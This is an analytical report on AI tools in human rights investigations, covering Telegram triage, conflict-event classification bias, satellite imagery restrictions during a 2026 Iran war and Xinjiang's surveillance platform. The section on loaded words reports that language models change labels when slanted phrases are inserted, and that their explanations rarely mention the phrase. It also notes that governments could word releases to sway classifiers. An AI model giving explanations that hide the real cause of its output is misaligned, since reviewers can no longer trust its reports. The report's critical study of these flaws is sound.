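In June 2026, the investigative group Bellingcat published a guide to training software to look for civilian harm on Telegram, where witnesses, soldiers and local media upload thousands of posts a day. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *How to Use AI to Help Find Civilian Harm* summarises the method. The software reads each post's text and estimates the probability that it documents harm to civilians, using signs such as damaged buildings, casualties and medical emergencies. Investigators then start with the highest-scoring posts. Keyword searches work less well because they miss typing errors and new slang. Because the ranking uses text, staff also watch fewer irrelevant graphic videos.

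The summary gives no figures for precision or recall. Researchers who trained a language model to detect mentions of human rights violations in Telegram posts about the war in Ukraine reached an F2 score of 0.71, against 0.33 for the standard version of the same model. The F2 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ but gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

Classifiers with very different error rates can get the same score of this kind. A classifier scores about 0.71 if it finds 79% of the relevant posts and half of its alarms are false, but also if it finds 67% and only a tenth are false. A team that can read every alarm should prefer the first classifier because it finds more of the relevant posts.

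Investigators can estimate how many relevant posts their software misses by reading a random sample of the posts it ranked low. In a hypothetical example, a team reads the top 300 of 10,000 posts and finds 70 that document harm. It then reads 500 of the other 9,700, chosen at random, and finds two. That suggests the team missed about 39 posts in all by reading only the top 300, and that its recall, the share of relevant posts it found there, was about 64%. Because this estimate rests on only two posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere between about 33% and 93%. The check takes a few days of reading, and any group that publishes totals based on ranked posts should do it.

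A similar system already helps count Russia's war dead. Its makers told GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network, that they could not have kept up even if the whole team had done nothing else. They read hundreds of obituaries and built a list of keywords by trial and error. A program uses the list to collect posts, and a neural network they call Charon processes them. Deaths are easier to find than abuses, though, because people writing an obituary usually state that someone has died, while someone posting about a shelled clinic may mention only a loud bang near the market.

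People still do most of the verification. Bellingcat's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how trained volunteers check the locations that online investigators have proposed for incidents in Ukraine. Bellingcat's own researchers vet every contribution, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Bellingcat collects, verifies and archives digital evidence of war crimes*. The investigators tested their method in a mock court hearing in 2021.

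In 2025 the Justice & Accountability Unit, which Bellingcat runs with lawyers from the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), gave Ukraine's prosecutor general a set of more than 240 incidents related to the destruction of the Nova Kakhovka dam. GLAN's *The Justice & Accountability Unit* says the unit wrote a new methodology for collecting and verifying that material. An automated ranking could have shortened the search for such incidents, but the prosecutor will need to know how each one was verified.

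### Looking for weapons in video archives

The object an investigator is looking for sometimes appears for only a few seconds in a long video. An object detector is a program that examines individual frames and marks where it finds, say, a cluster bomb. Training one normally takes thousands of labelled photographs, but few photographs of rare munitions exist. Developers can instead make a three-dimensional model of the weapon and generate pictures of it in different lighting, half buried or broken.

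The British innovation charity Nesta describes an experiment with a detector trained on synthetic images of this kind to find British-made cluster munitions in footage of airstrikes faster than people could. The results were preliminary when Nesta described them, so they don't show how well the detector would work on an unfamiliar archive.

False alarms add up quickly in video. Ten minutes of footage at 25 frames per second contains 15,000 frames, so a detector that wrongly marks one frame in a thousand would raise about 15 false alarms. Checking one frame per second would cut this to fewer than one, but could miss a bomb that is visible for half a second.

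A correct detection can help to identify the manufacturer, which matters if lawyers want to challenge a government's arms exports. It is weaker evidence of who dropped the bomb, because several air forces may own the same model. That is a serious problem in Syria, where Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, has archived thousands of alleged incidents variously involving American-led, Russian and Turkish forces. Researchers at King's College London are training an image tool on that archive. The university's *King's-led project explores responsible use of AI in military violence investigations* says the project will examine how the tool might supplement the judgement of Airwars' researchers.

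### Names in captured files

The fall of the Assad government left investigators with a huge number of paper records. The German broadcaster NDR obtained more than 134,000 Syrian security and intelligence records and shared them with 24 media partners and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). ICIJ reports that officials and investigators think it could take more than a decade to find answers for the families of the disappeared. More than 130,000 people are still unaccounted for, according to Syria in Transition's *Assad's machinery of disappearance*.

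The method used in Burkina Faso would in principle work here too. Software would read the scanned pages, a language model would extract names, dates, prisons and signatures, and people would search the results. But handwriting and faint stamps are harder to read than television captions, and many men share a name. If the software combines two prisoners' records, a family may be told that their son died in a prison where he was never held. If it treats one officer as two people because a clerk spelled his name differently, the pattern of his signatures disappears.

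Police misconduct files pose a similar problem. An officer may appear in one file as the accused, in another as a witness and in a third as the author of the report. A language model that extracted every name correctly but confused the roles would list innocent officers as the accused. For both kinds of record, the database should link each extracted fact to the page it came from, and nobody should tell a family or accuse an officer before reading that page.

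Investigators and victims' groups already use AI in such work, but it is too early to say that families have benefited much. Bouchebel (2026) writes in *The room she kept ready, and the promises of AI* that AI still seems to bring more questions than effective results and support for victims.

### When a massacre becomes a battle

After finding a report of violence, someone has to decide what kind of violence it describes. If soldiers kill 20 villagers and the army announces that it has killed 20 rebels, a database might record either an attack on civilians or a battle. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested how six language models made such choices, using events in Nigeria and Cameroon that ACLED's staff had already classified.

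They used 1,000 events from each country, half involving state forces and half involving other armed groups. Each model had to assign an event's description to one of six categories, including battles and violence against civilians. Muki and Owolabi call it false legitimation when a model labels violence against civilians as a battle, and false illegitimation when it labels a battle as violence against civilians. (The terms are a little loose, since soldiers can commit crimes during a battle.)

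Four of the models were general-purpose ones that anyone can download. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of the task drawn from 81,104 African events in ACLED. The results for Cameroon were as follows.

| Model | Battles labelled as violence against civilians (of 339) | Violence against civilians labelled as battles (of 362) | Accuracy over all six categories |
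|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 (18.29%) | 0 | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 (10.32%) | 0 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 16 (4.72%) | 6 (1.66%) | 70% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14 (4.13%) | 6 (1.66%) | 66% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 2 (0.59%) | 1 (0.28%) | 94% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 (0.29%) | 3 (0.83%) | 96% |

Gemma labeled 62 battles as attacks on civilians, but it labeled no attacks on civilians as battles. These mistakes would be tolerable in triage, where they would waste an analyst's time. If they were included in a published count of attacks on civilians, the count would unfairly implicate whoever fought those battles. The opposite mistake, false legitimation, is more dangerous for accountability, because an analyst who trusts the label may never look at the event again.

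Fine-tuning almost eliminated both errors. Adding a few worked examples to the instructions, which is much cheaper, had erratic effects. Without examples, Llama had not labelled any attacks on civilians as battles. With five, it started to do so, and its errors looked neutral because they were almost evenly split, with 12 in one direction and 13 in the other. OLMo wrongly labelled 11 battles with three examples and 38 with five.

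### Does the software favour governments?

The study's most striking claim is that, in Nigeria, models legitimised state forces 36.5% more often than other armed groups "in identical tactical contexts". The figure comes from a measure called statistical parity difference:

$$\text{SPD} = P(\text{labelled V} \mid \text{state}) - P(\text{labelled V} \mid \text{non-state})$$

V is the category of violence against civilians. The detailed results show a gap of 36.4 percentage points for the general-purpose Llama and 31.7 for its fine-tuned version, so the 36.5% in the abstract appears to be an error for 36.4.

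More seriously, this measure does not compare the models' labels with the correct ones. If rebels and militias attacked civilians in a larger share of their events than soldiers and police did, even a perfect classifier would show a gap. AfroConfliBERT's gap in Nigeria was 30.7 points, although it misclassified only 28 of the 1,000 events. With 500 events in each group, 28 errors can change the gap by at most 5.6 points, so at least 25 points of it must have been in ACLED's own classifications. The events differed in more than who took part, and the 36.5% figure is not an error rate.

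A better test measures recall, which is how often each model recognised the events that ACLED classed as violence against civilians. In Nigeria, Mistral's recall was 22.5 points lower when state forces were responsible, and OLMo's was 12.5 points lower. These are real errors, and they favour the government. Llama's recall showed no difference, but it was 17.7 points more likely to wrongly label other events as violence against civilians when the armed group involved was not part of the state. Fine-tuning reduced the problem but did not remove it. AfroConfliLLAMA's recall was still 6.6 points lower for state violence, while AfroConfliBERT's 4-point difference could have been due to chance.

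The bias did not always favour governments. In Cameroon, OLMo was better at recognising violence by the state, and AfroConfliBERT was more likely to produce false accusations against state forces. An organisation can't assume which way its model is biased, so it has to test the model on events from the country it is watching.

Even a model that matched ACLED's records perfectly could reproduce the gaps in them. Human Rights Watch found that about 56% of the cases it documented in Burkina Faso did not appear in the database. For some of the others, ACLED gave a lower death toll, partly because it sometimes relied on sources close to the government. Fine-tuning on such records may teach a model to repeat an army's version of events, and testing the model against the same records would not reveal the problem.

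### Loaded words and unreliable explanations

Muki and Owolabi also inserted phrases into the descriptions to see whether the labels changed. In Nigeria, adding "unprovoked" changed 21% of the labels and "using excessive force" changed 19%, compared with 4% for neutral additions. The general-purpose models were much more susceptible than the fine-tuned ones. The study's highest figure, 66.7% for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, represents four changed labels in only six trials.

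Calling an attack unprovoked adds some information, so a changed label isn't always a mistake. But the result is a reason to be careful about sources, because armies and human rights groups describe the same killings in different words, and a classifier that responds to tone will partly label reports by who wrote them. A government that knew this could word its press releases to influence the classifier.

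Asking the models to explain their labels offered little protection. When an inserted phrase changed Llama's label, its explanation nearly always changed too, but only 18% of the explanations mentioned the phrase. For Mistral the figure was 8%. A reviewer who read only the explanations would usually have missed the reason for the change.

Muki and Owolabi conclude that people must supervise such models. They estimate that even the strongest would need human review of about 47% of Cameroonian cases to stay above 80% accuracy. That estimate almost certainly excludes the fine-tuned models, which exceeded 94% without review. For an organisation with enough labelled events, fine-tuning a small model seems much better than using a general-purpose one unaltered.

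### Larger models

The four general-purpose models have only 3 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Muki and Owolabi chose them because they were fast and cheap, and the best current models may not make the same mistakes. They cite research in which GPT-4, a much larger model from 2023, outperformed expert coders at classifying political messages.

A large model can still be biased. Euronews (2026) reported on a test by Policy Genome in which DeepSeek, a Chinese model, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of instances when asked questions in Russian. Answering questions about a war is a different task from classifying descriptions of it, but anyone using such a model on Russian posts should test it in Russian.

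Witnesses may also ask chatbots for help, and bad advice could lead to the loss of evidence or of a witness's freedom. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 400 messages written as if by people who could not safely use their formal rights, such as stateless people or migrant workers tied to an employer. The messages never stated the obstacle outright, so a model had to infer it and then suggest something the person could actually do.

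All 15 models scored lower for advice than for understanding the situation, by an average of 0.81 points (24%) on a scale from 1 to 5. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for advice that the person could follow, a drop of only 5%. The next three models dropped by 12 to 13%. But GPT-6.1-Sol scored only 3.08 for the safety of its advice, and no other model did better. Its tone scored 4.76, so a frightened person could easily mistake its warmth for good judgement.

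Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the 15 AI models tested, also did the scoring. Iranmanesh and colleagues compared its scores with those of people from the regions concerned and of a second AI judge, and found close agreement on the samples they checked. *HearsayBench* suggests that a human rights group should not leave a chatbot to advise witnesses on whether to take a video to the police, particularly if the video shows the police. It does not test how well models sort evidence.

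### Putting a name to a face

Face recognition software converts a face into a list of numbers and searches a collection of known faces for the most similar lists. How often it accuses the wrong person depends heavily on the size of the collection. Suppose the software mistakes one stranger for another once in a million comparisons. A search of 10 million people would then produce about ten false matches on average, whether or not the right man was among them. A search of the 500 members of a battalion would produce a false match about once in 2,000 attempts. (These numbers are also invented, and blurred footage would make the error rate worse.)

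Investigators should therefore try to identify a fighter's unit before searching for the face. A database like the one for Burkina Faso could help, and older methods still work. Advice published by GIJN is to save a fighter's entire social media profile and then look for comrades in open friend lists. Face recognition might have spared the researchers in the Tadamon case in Syria months of browsing Facebook, but it would have given them only a candidate, which is far weaker evidence than their video interview with the officer.

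Ukraine's government has used face recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, which shows that the technology can work in war. But identifying a soldier does not show that he committed a crime, and a false match in the search for a living suspect can put an uninvolved person in danger.

Masks make mistaken identifications much more likely. A program can compare the eyes and forehead, but an image generator asked to remove the mask has to invent the rest of the face, just as a program that sharpens satellite images invents details such as roofs. After a masked US immigration agent shot Renee Good dead in Minneapolis in January 2026, people circulated AI-generated pictures of his supposed face, and strangers accused men who had nothing to do with the shooting. Nobody should run a face search on such a picture, because any match would be a real person who merely resembles an invented face.

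Even accurate software can harm bystanders. A video of a killing may show survivors, neighbours and other witnesses, and anyone who obtains the footage, including the government whose soldiers did the killing, can search for their faces. A fighter's list of friends includes relatives who have done nothing wrong. In its work on Burkina Faso, Human Rights Watch left out links to posts that could endanger the people shown or whoever filmed them.

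## Who can withhold the images and records

Investigators can use software to compare satellite images only if someone sells or gives them the images, and to rank videos only if witnesses can upload them. Companies and governments control both supplies, and they cut back both during the war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. That war is therefore a good test of how much investigators lose when these supplies shrink.

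### A power that nobody has formally used

Since 1992, every American company that photographs the Earth from orbit has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The licences provide for shutter control, a power to order a company to withhold images on national security grounds. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that this suits the government legally because the US constitution makes it very hard to stop a newspaper from publishing something, whereas a shutter control order goes to the company that took the picture. The newspaper receives no order itself, so it has little to challenge in court.

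The government has never formally invoked the power. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity on the one commercial satellite that could photograph the country in sharp detail. KeepTrack, a website for satellite enthusiasts, points out that this worked because there was only one supplier. By 2020 there were many, some foreign. An update to the rules that year reflected this change and required any restriction to cover the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

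Officials have not explained why they leave the power unused, and NOAA declined to comment to CJR. The most likely reason is that they can achieve more with a request than with an order. An order would have to comply with the 2020 limits and might prompt a lawsuit. A request can cover half a region for as long as a war lasts, and a company that agrees to it is simply deciding what to sell. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* notes that private satellite companies have no obligation to release their data promptly.

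American satellite image companies have reasons to please the US government. Nearly 60% of Planet's revenue in one recent quarter came from defence and intelligence contracts, according to Michigan Public's *How governments have tried to hide information about the Iran war online* (2026). That figure includes foreign customers. Vantor (formerly Maxar), the other big American supplier, also has large contracts with the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies.

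Satellite companies were withholding images by request or agreement before this war. Semafor's *Satellite companies are restricting Gaza images* (2023) reported that companies restricted images of Gaza in 2023 after the New York Times used some to report the positions of Israeli tanks. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with satellite companies it did not name to limit images of its territory. Nathaniel Raymond, whose Yale lab studied El Fasher, told CJR that the 2026 limits were business as usual, except that this time the public knew about them.

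### From four days to indefinitely

On 6 March 2026 Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and adjacent conflict zones by four days. Within a week it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. CJR dates the extension to 11 March, but CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) describes a note to customers sent on 9 March. At that stage Planet's spokesperson said that no government had directed the change, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

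On 4 April Planet told customers that it would withhold the images indefinitely, this time citing the US government. Washington had asked all suppliers to do the same, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The hold applied to images taken since 9 March and covered Iran, Iraq, Israel, Lebanon and the Gulf states, according to Karra's *Satellite Imaging in the Fog of War*. Planet kept the right to release images that it judged urgent or in the public interest. It called this "managed distribution", according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026).

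Vantor's restrictions are harder to date because the company presents them as standing policy. In wartime, it may limit who can order new images or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces are operating or that an adversary is attacking. It said in March that journalists in its news programme would face no delays, though it had never given them images of American or allied forces. But Michigan Public reports that by mid-March both Vantor and Planet had stopped distributing images of the region to the press. Vantor also told CJR that it had received no explicit request from the US government. That is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the government had asked every supplier, unless its request to Vantor was less explicit.

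SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had lifted its restrictions around the beginning of the month, after nearly four months. Planet had expected to keep them until the conflict ended. American attacks on Iran resumed on 7 July. The reopened archive held roughly 250,000 images, in which the BBC found damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News.

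What happened next is less clear. On 11 November the New York Times published an opinion piece by Zach Toombs, a journalist, and Ollie Ballinger, who devised the radar test for war damage. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) presented the piece as revealing new pressure on the companies. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) was still reporting on 30 November that companies were withholding images at Washington's request, but neither article gives a date for any request after April's. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises the same opinion piece and adds that Planet had partly restored access by the time it appeared. Abdel-Ghani's article includes a Planet photograph of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

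In early December, researchers could get some of Planet's images of the region but could not count on getting all of them. The pressure that was certainly new came from Congress. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported on 2 December that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to plan how to regulate the commercial satellite industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government.

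### Would Iran have aimed with them?

Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians. That concern is reasonable, because an image a few hours old can show where aircraft are parked or where troops sleep. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepts the concern but told CJR that a two-week delay already solves the targeting problem. He found the reasoning for an indefinite hold weak.

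Lair is surely right about ships, aircraft and troops, because they move, but less obviously right about radar stations. Iran could still use a two-week-old image to see whether a drone had destroyed one or to decide whether to send another. That is a reason to delay images of American bases for longer. It does not apply to Gaza or southern Lebanon, which the restrictions also covered. Abdel-Ghani notes that American forces are not officially stationed in all of the restricted areas.

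It also matters whether Iran needed American images at all. CJR found no evidence in May that Iranian forces had used any. Iran had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, and several news organisations reported that it was getting images from China and targeting data from Russia. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. If so, the hold cost journalists and aid workers far more than it cost Iran. (Washington did try to close the other route, by imposing sanctions on three Chinese firms in May.)

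Lair guessed that embarrassment drove the decision. In the first days of the war, reporters used satellite images to show that the United States had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, and that Iran had done more damage to American bases than the Pentagon admitted. The restrictions followed within a week. But Iran was firing at those bases in the same week, so the timing fits the security explanation equally well, and no official has published anything that would show which explanation is right.

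### What a delay costs

If a 14-day delay had applied to El Fasher in Sudan, the Yale lab would not have seen the images taken on 27 October 2025 until 10 November. In fact, it began publishing within a day of their being taken. The delayed images would have been just as good as evidence at a trial, but too late for anyone hoping to get people out.

Delay also gives an accused government time to establish its own version of events. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still disagree about what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that without recent images his team can still publish, but has to qualify its findings more heavily until it can see the site.

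A four-month hold can leave a court without evidence, even though the archive came back. Planet has a fleet that photographs almost everywhere daily, but its sharpest images come from other satellites that someone has to point at a target, as Middle East Forum explains. If no investigator can place an order in the week after a strike, there may be no sharp picture of the crater to release later, and a bulldozer may have filled it in by the time the hold ends.

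### Making do

When the American images stopped, investigators turned first to Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, which provides Sentinel satellite images for free. The New York Times used them to show how much of southern Lebanon's towns Israel had destroyed, and Reuters used them to find a suspected oil spill of dozens of square kilometres near Iran's Kharg Island. The images can show things that large, but not a missile hole in a roof, which would fit inside a single Sentinel-2 pixel.

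Investigators next turned to radar, as others had in Gaza in 2023. Scientific American reported that two American researchers, Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, had used free radar data to estimate that Israel might have damaged or destroyed more than half of the buildings in northern Gaza by mid-November of that year. In April 2026 Bellingcat released a tool that looks for damage across Iran and the Gulf in Sentinel-1 radar images.

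Radar keeps automated damage detection running during a blackout, but people still need sharper images to check the results. Without them, investigators have no good way to remove the many false alarms that Ballinger's test raises, and no one can label new examples to train a better classifier. Abdel-Ghani adds that the restrictions make it harder to establish what a destroyed building was and which weapon hit it, facts that often determine whether a strike was lawful.

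Suppliers outside the United States still sold sharp images. France's Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for one, so investigators can afford to check a single strike but not to monitor a country daily. They also bought from resellers in Germany, South Korea and Australia. IBTimes UK's *US Bases Across Eight Countries Hit, Hundreds of Millions in Damage* reports that BBC Verify used images from suppliers in several countries to find that Iran had hit at least 20 American military sites. A well-funded newsroom could evidently work around the hold. Emily Tripp, who directs the casualty monitor Airwars, worries about groups with less money. She told CJR that people with power are coming to require expensive commercial images before they believe an account of harm.

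Iran's state-affiliated media provided the strangest substitute by publishing satellite images of the damage to American bases. The Washington Post identified the locations shown in 128 of them and compared 109 with Sentinel-2 images, according to Kelevitch (2026) in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. Reporters also laid the Iranian images over the last available ones from Planet. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American sites.

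This method is sound but limited. If Iran had invented a burned hangar, the Sentinel-2 image would probably have shown the hangar intact. A forged change only 3 m wide would have been much more likely to go undetected. The bigger weakness is that Iran chose which images to publish. In older Planet images, the reporters found ten damaged structures that Iran's pictures had left out, and a government that publicizes its hits on enemy bases has no reason to release a picture of an apartment block it hit by mistake.

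Kelevitch argues that a country that buys its own satellites mostly changes who can interfere. The United Arab Emirates controls five high-resolution radar satellites that the US government cannot switch off. But it made them with a Finnish company, and Finland applies EU export controls. Most human rights groups could not afford such a satellite, and the Emirates probably would not share pictures of its own army's strikes with them.

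### A day's delay from Europe

The EU's Copernicus programme has an official policy of free and open data, with exceptions for security. On 26 May the United States asked the EU to delay the release of Sentinel images over the Gulf, and the EU agreed in a decision dated 13 July, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). The delay is 24 hours. Two weeks later the EU removed the decision from its public record but kept the delay in place.

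In October, Bellingcat discovered another restriction on satellite images, which the EU had never announced. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, compared when the satellites took images with when users could get them. Since 28 March, images of all of Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank, and a stretch of the eastern Mediterranean had been arriving a day late. After Israeli forces demolished homes in Hebron in October, a Sentinel-2 satellite photographed the city on the 26th, but researchers could not see its western half until the 27th.

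An EU spokesperson told Bellingcat that the delay was meant to reduce threats arising from the war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbours, and had nothing to do with events in Gaza. The spokesperson said all member states had agreed to it, but would not say whether American ships in the Mediterranean were the reason or whether there were other delays.

A 24-hour delay makes almost no difference to automated damage mapping, which relies on radar images taken days or weeks apart. The secrecy of the delay is more troubling, because researchers who don't know about it may blame a missing image on cloud or a technical fault, and people outside the EU's institutions might not notice if the delay grew to two weeks.

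### Cutting off the people with phones

Satellite images and phone videos are most useful together. A video may show who fired, and a satellite image can confirm where. In the Iran war, one side's government restricted phone videos, and the other side's government asked companies to withhold satellite images.

Iran imposed a near-total internet blackout during protests at the start of 2026 and kept it in force during the war. CJR reported that by May it was the longest such blackout in history. In the 12-day war of 2025, by contrast, Iranians had posted widely about the bombing until restrictions began in the second week. Some footage still got out in 2026, but much of it came through Telegram channels that support the government. Software that ranks Telegram posts by likely harm to civilians would still have produced a list, but much of it would have come from what the government's supporters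 chose to post, which would rarely have included security forces killing a protester.

Videos on people's phones survive an internet shutdown, and some people will post theirs when the connection returns, if they still have the phone and dare to. Arrests make that less likely. Qatar said in early March that it had arrested more than 300 people for filming and for spreading misleading information, and police in Abu Dhabi reported 375 arrests on similar grounds, according to Michigan Public. Neither figure separates people who filmed a real strike from people who spread a false rumour.

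### Deleted by software

Platforms use classifiers to find graphic violence and terrorist propaganda, and they often remove a video before anyone has complained about it. They also keep digital fingerprints of banned videos so that software can block later copies. But the same footage can be a militia's boast or a witness's evidence, depending on who posted it and why, and software cannot determine that from the images alone.

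In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and it took down large numbers of videos from channels that documented the Syrian war. It restored some after the owners protested. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 items on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that its reports had cited since 2007, and found that 619 of them, or 11%, were gone. The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves footage of the war, told Human Rights Watch that about 21% of the YouTube videos in its collection were no longer online.

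Such counts can't show how much of the loss the software caused, since people also delete their own videos and close their accounts. They also leave out the most important losses, the videos that disappeared before any investigator had seen them. Platforms have good reasons to remove footage of killings quickly, since it can recruit fighters and traumatise viewers, but they can hide a video from the public without destroying it. The International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relied partly on videos of executions posted on social media, which an efficient enough filter would have blocked on upload.

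### Ending the grant

A government can also stop paying for the work. The US State Department funded the Yale lab's project to trace Ukrainian children whom Russia had taken from occupied areas, but ended the funding in early 2025. Members of Congress said they had reason to believe that the project's data had been deleted. The State Department denied this, then restored funding for a few weeks so that the lab could give the data to Europol, the EU's police agency.

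The data survived, and the lab went on to document the killings in El Fasher that autumn, but the American-funded search for more of the children stopped. A funding cut attracts less attention than a blackout, and nobody has to defend it as censorship, because governments often end grants for ordinary reasons.

Free images depend on public money too. Landsat, the American satellite programme that has photographed the Earth since 1972, has one of the few long archives that anyone can use for free. CJR reports that the Trump administration has defunded the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether commercial companies could take it over. Any company that did would face the same pressures as Planet.

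## How automated surveillance and targeting obscure responsibility

Automated surveillance and targeting make it hard to establish who was responsible for an abuse, whereas the loss of satellite images makes it hard to show that the abuse happened. A family may know that the police took their daughter, or that a bomb hit their house, but have no way of finding out who picked her name or their address.

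The decision to act against someone usually happens in stages. An agency pools records that separate offices used to keep, such as those of phone calls, train tickets and petrol purchases. Software searches the pool and flags anyone who matches a rule or scores above a threshold. An official acts on the flag, often under time pressure. If somebody later asks why, the official can cite the flag. The designer can say the software only made a suggestion, the vendor can say it sold a general-purpose product, and the commander can say trained staff checked every case.

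Secrecy is part of the difficulty, since outsiders can't see the rules or the data. Responsibility can also be spread across so many people, each doing a small part, that nobody seems to have decided anything. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it, can turn a human check into a formality. And some repression, such as a text message or a visit before dawn, is so quiet that nobody films it. These problems need different remedies. Publishing the rules would end the secrecy, for example, but it wouldn't stop officers from trusting the system's output too much.

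### The policing platform in Xinjiang

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in north-western China. By 2019 the government was holding up to a million people there in "political education" camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch describes as credible in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). To help decide whom to detain, officials used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits.

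Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers used to access the platform, and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. The researchers could read the app's instructions to officers, but because they never logged in or connected to the servers, they could learn little about how the central system worked.

Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules. If the person driving a car was not its registered owner, for example, the app prompted an officer to investigate. Other triggers included using too much electricity, leaving one's registered area without permission and using any of 51 network tools, such as WhatsApp. Human Rights Watch doubted that the system was as sophisticated as the authorities advertised. The use of simple rules matters for responsibility because one person wrote each rule and another approved it, whereas a pattern learned by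 a neural network may have no obvious author.

Most of the app's rules did not mention religion or ethnicity, which makes it easier for the government to deny targeting anyone. But in an Associated Press investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, Kang (2025) found that administrators also graded people, often on a 100-point scale. They deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur. If each deduction were ten points, a bearded 30-year-old Uyghur man would start at 70.

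Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform had flagged one detainee, whom the report calls Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Her entry gave the length of the calls in seconds. When researchers called the number, Ms. T's sister answered.

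Officials cited terrorism or extremism for only about a tenth of the people on the list, and they did not accuse those people of violence. About four in five of this group were on the list because of something a relative had done or allegedly done.

### Obedience and automation bias

In one week of 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them. A former engineer for the Xinjiang government told Kang that officers heard from their superiors that "computers cannot lie". But the cameras often misidentified people, and engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that police could release hundreds of people whom the software had wrongly classified as high-risk.

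The case of Parida Qabylqai, a military hospital pharmacist who had visited her parents in Kazakhstan, looks like automation bias. Her boss first assumed that her listing was a mistake. Then he looked up her name in the system, found it, and told her she would end up in the camps.

Fear explains much of what might look like trust in the app. The app scored officials on how well they carried out their tasks, and the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal, so an officer who knew that a flag was nonsense could have obeyed it anyway. In 2019, an official told Human Rights Watch that his colleagues had met local arrest quotas by detaining drunkards and people they thought lazy and accusing them of extremism. Later, tired of the work, they asked villagers leading questions so that they could record that all was well. These officials were deciding whom to detain and whom to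 let off. The quota was an order from above, so it is better evidence of who was responsible than any flag.

The replies to investigators show how far responsibility had spread.

| Who | Part in the system | Reply or excuse |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Made i2, the police analysis software that Landasoft resold and then copied | Cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no control over misuse of old systems |
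| Landasoft | Wrote software that compiled dossiers and issued alerts | None |
| CETC, a state-owned military contractor | Won the contract to build the platform | None |
| Camp staff | Held the people whom the platform had listed | Did not need to explain, because the name was on the list |
| Xinjiang government | Ran the campaign | Surveillance prevents terrorism and crime, and targets no ethnic group |

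IBM's reply is more convincing about the 2017 arrests than about its earlier sales pitch. In August 2009, IBM cited the previous month's riots in Xinjiang in a pamphlet offering Chinese officials technology to prevent problems before they happened. Still, IBM did not detain anyone. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest, and Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part. Police and other administrative officials made the decision alone. Outsiders may not know these officials' names, but there is little doubt about which offices they worked for.

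### Arrests that leave nothing to film

Surveillance can also prevent a protest that bystanders might have recorded. The Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province, want to petition the central government about land that local officials seized. The authorities receive data on their train tickets, hotel bookings and calls. Kang reports that the family has tried to reach Beijing 20 times in the past few years, and that masked men have seized them, often before they could set off. A crowd with phones might have filmed a protest outside a government building in Beijing, but usually only the police have footage of a seizure at a rural house ringed with more than a dozen police cameras.

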